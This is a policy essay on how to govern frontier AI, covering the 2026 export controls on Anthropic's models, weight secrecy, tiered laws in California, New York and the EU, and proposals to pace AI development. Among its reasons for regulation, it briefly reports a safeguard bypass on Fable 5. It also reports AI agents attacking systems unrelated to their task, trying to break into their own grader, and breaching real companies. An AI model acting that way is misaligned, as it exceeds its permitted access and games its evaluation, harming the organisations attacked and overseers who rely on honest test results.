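| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every eleven and a half months, as officials tried to keep up with ordinary computers. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, passed the 2,000 mark, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small computers that each fell below it. Meanwhile, the danger that had justified the rule had not changed. American scientists had designed the first hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s with computers far slower than any desktop of the 1990s.

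These computers were physical goods made by a few well-known companies, and the control still failed. A fixed compute threshold for AI has the same weakness.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of its investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

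On 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to its two newest models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have either model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls it the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

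Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. The Council on Foreign Relations called the result "tantamount to a blanket ban".

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the partners were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI also had to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners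 at launch.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The company made four commitments:

- to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
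- to tell the government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard

Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required that approval. Trump's executive order on voluntary testing was ten days old when the letter arrived, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

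The episode also came closer to what Andreessen feared than anything the Biden administration did in public. Techdirt complained that some of the investors who had warned about Biden were now cheering Trump on.

### What the government left unexplained

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had cited a rule about exports that might help military intelligence agencies in listed countries, including Russia and China. He did not say how the models would help those agencies, or why a rule about those countries should apply to a user in Canada.

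David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his claim that a trusted partner had found a bypass serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack.

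If those tests are right, the order did not keep anything in Amazon's report from foreign hackers. The tests come from a company that wanted its product back, but officials have offered little to rebut them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

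A better defence of the order is that a bypass found within days of release suggested that worse ones would follow. If one had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, officials could not have undone the damage. This is a reasonable argument for pausing Fable 5 until Anthropic had improved its safeguards, but a poor one for restricting access by nationality, because the rule as written would have let American criminals keep using the model.

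The choice of target is also hard to explain. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

### Whether an answer from a chatbot is an export

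Export law covers technology as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

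The department had never applied this to someone who only sends questions to a model. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the technology or the source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

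The Commerce Department could reply that access does give away the technology, because foreign developers can distil a model from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply would probably fail. The rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The essay adds that the rules exempt software that has already been widely disseminated.

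Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court is now less likely to settle the question. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Such a threat can be effective even if its legal basis is weak, because few developers can do without their best product during a lawsuit.

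### Sherman's argument about intangible goods

Justin Sherman argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists during the shutdown that the historical record was against the government, because export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods (*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, 2026). Encryption is the clearest case in his favour. In 2014 and 2015, the Commerce Department also proposed controls on "intrusion software", which people use to break into computers. According to Learn Export Compliance, the effort lapsed in 2016 because of opposition from industry and civil society, who argued in part that security specialists needed the same tools for defence.

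The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Desktop computers were physical, but their performance outgrew the export limits. Detailed weapon designs are intangible, yet much of that information has stayed secret for decades, despite spies such as Klaus Fuchs. Control may therefore depend less on whether a good is physical than on how many people can supply it and how many have an ordinary use for it. Few people could design a warhead, and hardly anyone outside governments had a reason to. By 1999, developers in dozens of countries made encryption software, and every online shop needed it.

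Frontier AI falls between the two. It has even more ordinary uses than encryption, but only a few developers can supply the best models. Sherman's generalisation is a good reason to expect some AI software to get past controls, though it probably overstates the problem for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

### Access, weights and methods

Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model because the legal case for controlling each is different. A slightly different division is more useful for choosing between the computing and nuclear precedents.

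| What someone obtains | What it lets them do | Whether anyone can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Ask questions and get answers | Yes, within hours |
| The weights file | Run and modify the model privately, given enough chips | No |
| The training methods | Build a new model, given chips, data and skill | No |

The closest precedent for withholding access to AI is the supply of nuclear fuel. The United States built the Tarapur power station in India and supplied its enriched uranium, but never gave India the means to enrich its own. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the conditions for supplying fuel, and India would not accept them. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. A supplier can cut off a service at once, but the customer suffers only until it finds another supplier. For AI, the replacement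 would usually be an open-weight model some months behind the frontier.

Tech Policy Press suggests that access to a hosted model may be even harder to regulate than software. That is true when the aim is to block only some users, because a foreigner can connect through an American company or lie about citizenship, and checking hundreds of millions of passports would be expensive and intrusive. Cutting off everyone is easy, as the events of June showed. To keep a dangerous ability from particular people, the government would do better to approve a short list of users, as it did with Mythos 5, than to exclude most of the world from a consumer product.

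**Weights.** While a developer keeps the weights private, nuclear secrecy is the better precedent. A few people can copy the file, and guards, passwords and background checks can protect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that nobody does is

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

over one year, but only 0.999^2,000 ≈ 14% over ten. A hydrogen bomb design stays dangerous for decades, so officials need the ten-year figure to be good. The weights of a model matter much less once others can download something equally capable, so their secrecy may have to last only a year or so. In this respect, AI is easier to keep secret than the bomb.

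After a leak or a release, the encryption precedent applies fully. Like PGP, the weights are then on computers in many countries, and an export rule can at most punish whoever sent the first copy.

The United States has had an export rule on model weights but never enforced it. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. According to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, it required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On Kaplan's figures, the rule would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

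The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule removed the export category for weights. The Commerce Department had tried to control a model five months earlier, but now returned to controlling hardware. The new rule restricted chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, with a limit equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s.

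Dropping the category was probably a mistake. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, and a rule against sending them abroad would have affected few ordinary customers, because customers never receive the weights. The rule would mainly have burdened developers' foreign employees, some of whom would be needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. Exemptions like the one Lutnick granted on 26 June could have solved that problem.

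For training methods, computing is a much stronger precedent than nuclear technology. A training method can fit in a short paper, has countless harmless uses, and can be discovered independently. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, but this delayed everyone else very little, because academics in California independently invented the technique and published it within a few years. It went on to secure most online shopping.

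A law that made AI methods secret from birth would face the constitutional question that the government avoided in the Progressive and Bernstein cases. If a secret leaked, scarce materials would also offer less protection than they did with nuclear weapons, because the chips needed to use an AI method are far easier to obtain than plutonium. The law would also be hard to administer. Most people who knew how to design a bomb worked for the government or its contractors and had security clearances, whereas AI researchers work for private companies and universities in many countries, and many of those in the United States are foreign citizens. If the law barred foreign citizens from secret work, American developers would lose some of their best staff, who could take their knowledge to rivals abroad.

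## Tiered rules: strict duties for the largest developers only

The frontier AI laws passed so far mostly draw on both comparisons. They put special duties on the few developers that train the most powerful models, as governments do with reactor owners, and require little of the thousands of firms that build products on those models.

Nuclear regulation has tiers too. Many smoke detectors contain a speck of radioactive americium, and Americans can own one without a licence. A hospital needs a licence for the radioactive sources it uses to treat cancer, and a power company goes through years of review before it can build a reactor. Officials can sort these cases easily because they know what each material can do. Lawmakers have to guess which AI models will be dangerous, using rough tests.

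### Computing, revenue and ability

The most common test is the amount of computing used in training. A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve, and it also misses ability that a model gains by training on another model's answers. Such a model benefits from the computing used to train the other one, which the thresholds in California and New York don't mention.

A revenue test spares small firms, which are least able to afford lawyers. But revenue doesn't measure what a company's models can do, so a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would count as small. The test is also slow, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales jump past the limit in March doesn't take on the full duties until the following January.

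Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger. But the results come only after training, and someone has to test a model to find out whether it belongs in the tier. A developer that wants to stay out of the tier also has a reason to test less thoroughly, since models often score better when testers give them more time, tools and attempts.

California and New York combine computing with revenue and reserve the full duties for developers that meet both tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test catches 90% of the dangerous developers and that the two fail independently. Requiring both catches

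0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of them, while requiring either one catches

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%.

The second rule would also cover many more harmless firms, and lawmakers in both states chose to avoid that.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strictest law in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold because of their abilities or number of users. The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a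 model.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It sets the line at 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this includes any later fine-tuning. The law firm Mayer Brown lists four main duties in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025):

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks
- publish a report before releasing a new frontier model
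- send risk assessments to the state's emergency office
- report critical safety incidents

The full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of this, including both thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must also register with an office in the state's financial regulator, which opened a portal for this in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what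 they first passed, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law that also starts in 2027.

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Trump's June executive order set up voluntary testing. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft gave officials 90 days to review a model, and that the final version cut this to 30 after industry objected. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the framework that followed in August has a classified threshold, so the public can't tell which models it covers. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala,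 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | From 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Classified |
| Main duties | Test, reduce risks, secure weights, report incidents | Publish plans and reports, report incidents in 15 days | Same, plus registration; report in 72 hours | Offer models for testing up to 30 days before release |
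| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the financial regulator | None |

Europe's penalties can be much larger than California's. A company with $81 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's rate in October, could owe about $2.4 billion in Europe. California's maximum is $1 million, which the same company earns in six and a half minutes.

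Kaplan's disclosure means that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law's reporting duty for new frontier models doesn't cover them. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but a less forthcoming developer that trained as efficiently could lawfully disclose very little. Europe's lower threshold would cover any of those models that used more than 10^25 operations in training.

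### How much control each rule gives the state

We can place these rules on a scale from how governments treated personal computers to how the United States treated nuclear technology in 1946.

| Degree of control | What the state does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Makes a careless developer pay its victims | Ordinary negligence law |
| Disclosure | Makes developers publish plans and report incidents | SB 53, the RAISE Act |
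| Testing | Makes developers test models, or tests them itself | EU AI Act; the federal framework, for volunteers |
| Licensing | Forbids training or release until officials agree | The Sanders-Casar bill |
| State ownership | Owns the technology and decides what to build | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |

New York's registration requirement is still a form of disclosure, because the financial regulator does not decide whether a registered company may train a model. The European law goes a little beyond testing, because the Commission can make a developer withdraw a model, although the developer does not need approval to release it.

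Several proposals would impose stricter duties in the United States. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' use of computing power, StateScoop reports in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

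### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the state disclosure laws but now thinks they are not enough. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that lawmakers could not have written good safety rules in 2023 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that disclosure was a way to find out. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

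He thinks today's AI is best compared to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. His main model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be officials or private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

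Aircraft certification differs from reactor licensing in ways that matter for AI. A power company needs permission before it builds a reactor, but an aircraft maker can design a plane, build a prototype and fly it under an experimental certificate before the design is approved. The FAA then decides whether the design meets its published standards, whether the factory can reproduce it reliably, and whether each finished plane matches it. One design approval can cover thousands of planes, while a reactor's operating licence covers one reactor at one site.

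Amodei's version similarly lets developers train a model but requires proof before they sell it, so officials don't have to judge a model before it exists. Approving a design once also suits software, since every copy of a model is identical. But approval before sale doesn't cover the risks during testing. The FAA keeps early test flights away from crowded areas, and the closest equivalent for AI is a test network with no connection to the internet. Anthropic's models broke into real companies in 2026 because that separation failed.

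Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying on the companies it regulates. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software that Boeing had not fully explained to the agency pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers at least as much, because it could not match the salaries they offer.

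Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps soon, and that governments would then need stricter measures. This is a sensible way to use both comparisons, but the essay names no test result that would show systems had reached that point. Without one, officials and developers will argue about whether they have, just when they most need to act.

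### Pacing the frontier

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

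His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, mainly China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Evaluators inside the company would fill the gap in the aviation model because they can examine a test before it starts. He says pacing would give developers an extra year or two to study the flaws in current models, without halting training. He considers these models far more informative than those of 2023.

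Ben Thompson called the plan "an unrealistic proposal that seems mostly geared to political control of AI". He later conceded that Amodei might be sincere, but added that a pause would also help the leading laboratories by giving them time to work through "overhangs", which are usually abilities that models already have but few people use yet.

A rough calculation supports the charge that the plan is unrealistic. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. If American developers moved at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the lead would shrink to

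7 − 0.5 × 12 = 1 month.

The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips. Still, the second step could use up most of the lead before the third produced anything. The first step avoids this problem because giving evaluators access takes a developer little time.

Thompson's worry about political control is also reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Amodei's June proposal would limit the government's authority to the four named risks and protect developers against favouritism, but these safeguards would help only if courts enforced them quickly.

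Karpf (2026) objects from the other direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that a race for customers makes the risks worse, but he does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is "currently winning that AI race".

### The antitrust suit

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted would be "legally challenging", and he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, a few days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

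The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors' parallel behaviour is not enough by itself, and public praise for a rival's essay seems to be even weaker evidence. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation.

An actual agreement to slow down would face much more antitrust risk, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a private group could not overrule it.

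A law that sets the pace would largely avoid this problem, because each developer would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. This may be partly why Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace at the frontier. He would let states set stricter rules and keep developers liable for harm even if they had complied with the law, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

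### A startup that adapts an open-weight model

Suppose a startup with 20 employees downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. It spends $5 million on further training and sells the result. At $2 per hour for each of the H100 chips described earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose also that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, used 6 × 10^25 operations (an invented figure) to train the original.

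Under the California and New York laws, the total is about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. That is below the 10^26 threshold, so neither law treats the adapted model as a frontier model, however capable it is.

If Moonshot had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the adapted model would count as a frontier model because the laws add the computing used for the original training to that used for later changes. The startup would probably still not count as a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines one by the computing that a person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup used only a small part of the total. A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the definition refers back to the rule that combines the computing. Even then, because its revenue is under $500 million, the startup would mostly have to publish basic facts about the model,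 report critical incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

In Europe, the original model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, so Moonshot has duties if it offers the model there. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The original took 6 × 10^25 operations, so the startup would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, which would cost about $28 million. It spent $5 million, so it is outside the top tier in Europe too.

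Whether the startup should be exempt from the strict duties depends on what the extra training does. If it taught the model to process insurance claims, a full risk plan and outside audits would cost a lot and protect nobody. If it taught the model to find flaws in power-station software, or removed the safeguards against helping with pathogens, the product could be much more dangerous than the original. Removing safeguards takes very little computing, so a rule based on the amount of computing used for extra training would miss some of the most dangerous changes.

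Aviation has a better rule for this. A company that makes a major change to somebody else's aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the change and its effects on the rest of the plane. Similarly, the AI startup could run standard tests for the four risks before and after its changes, and take on heavier duties only if the results got worse. This would work best if the government supplied the tests, because a firm with 20 employees is unlikely to have the specialists needed to design them, such as a virologist.

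California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need another law, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). But even a well-designed duty on the startup would not stop a criminal who downloaded the same weights. Moonshot's decision to publish them matters most, and no American state has much power over that decision.

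### Too weak for a catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe think the current tiers require far too little even of the developers they cover. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the House draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so a law that raised every developer to Anthropic's level would not satisfy such critics.

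The New York law gives them good reason to complain. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A company has to report harm from such a risk, a loss of control or theft of model weights that injures someone, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer outside a test. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody and probably meets none of these conditions, and Anthropic's four break-ins probably don't either. The law's 72-hour deadline therefore probably wouldn't have applied to the breach that OpenAI took 83 days to report.

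Aviation, like nuclear power, relies on reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers can report mistakes that hurt nobody. If an AI law requires reports only after someone is injured, regulators will miss most of this kind of information.

The developer also writes its own safety plan. New York makes a large developer follow the plan it publishes, but the developer can promise little from the start, or weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, nonetheless defends disclosure as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument was strong while nobody knew what to require, but it is weaker now that it is clear that a specific rule, such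 as reporting every unauthorised break-in, would have helped.

### Too helpful to the leaders

The opposite objection is that tiers protect the companies they cover from competition. Exempting small firms partly answers this, and according to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare companies that are not at the frontier. But a newcomer that succeeds will eventually reach the threshold. If the full duties cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million and about 0.01% for Anthropic. Some companies might sell to a larger rival instead of crossing the threshold alone.

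Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as a company's revenue rises from, say, $500 million to $5 billion, or by having the government pay for the tests. They should be more careful about exempting small companies from duties that concern the worst risks, because a contagious virus is just as dangerous if a small company's model helped design it.

The objection is weak against the laws in California and New York, since a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can also afford to publish a safety plan. It would be much stronger against Amodei's proposal, because waiting for approval hurts newcomers most.
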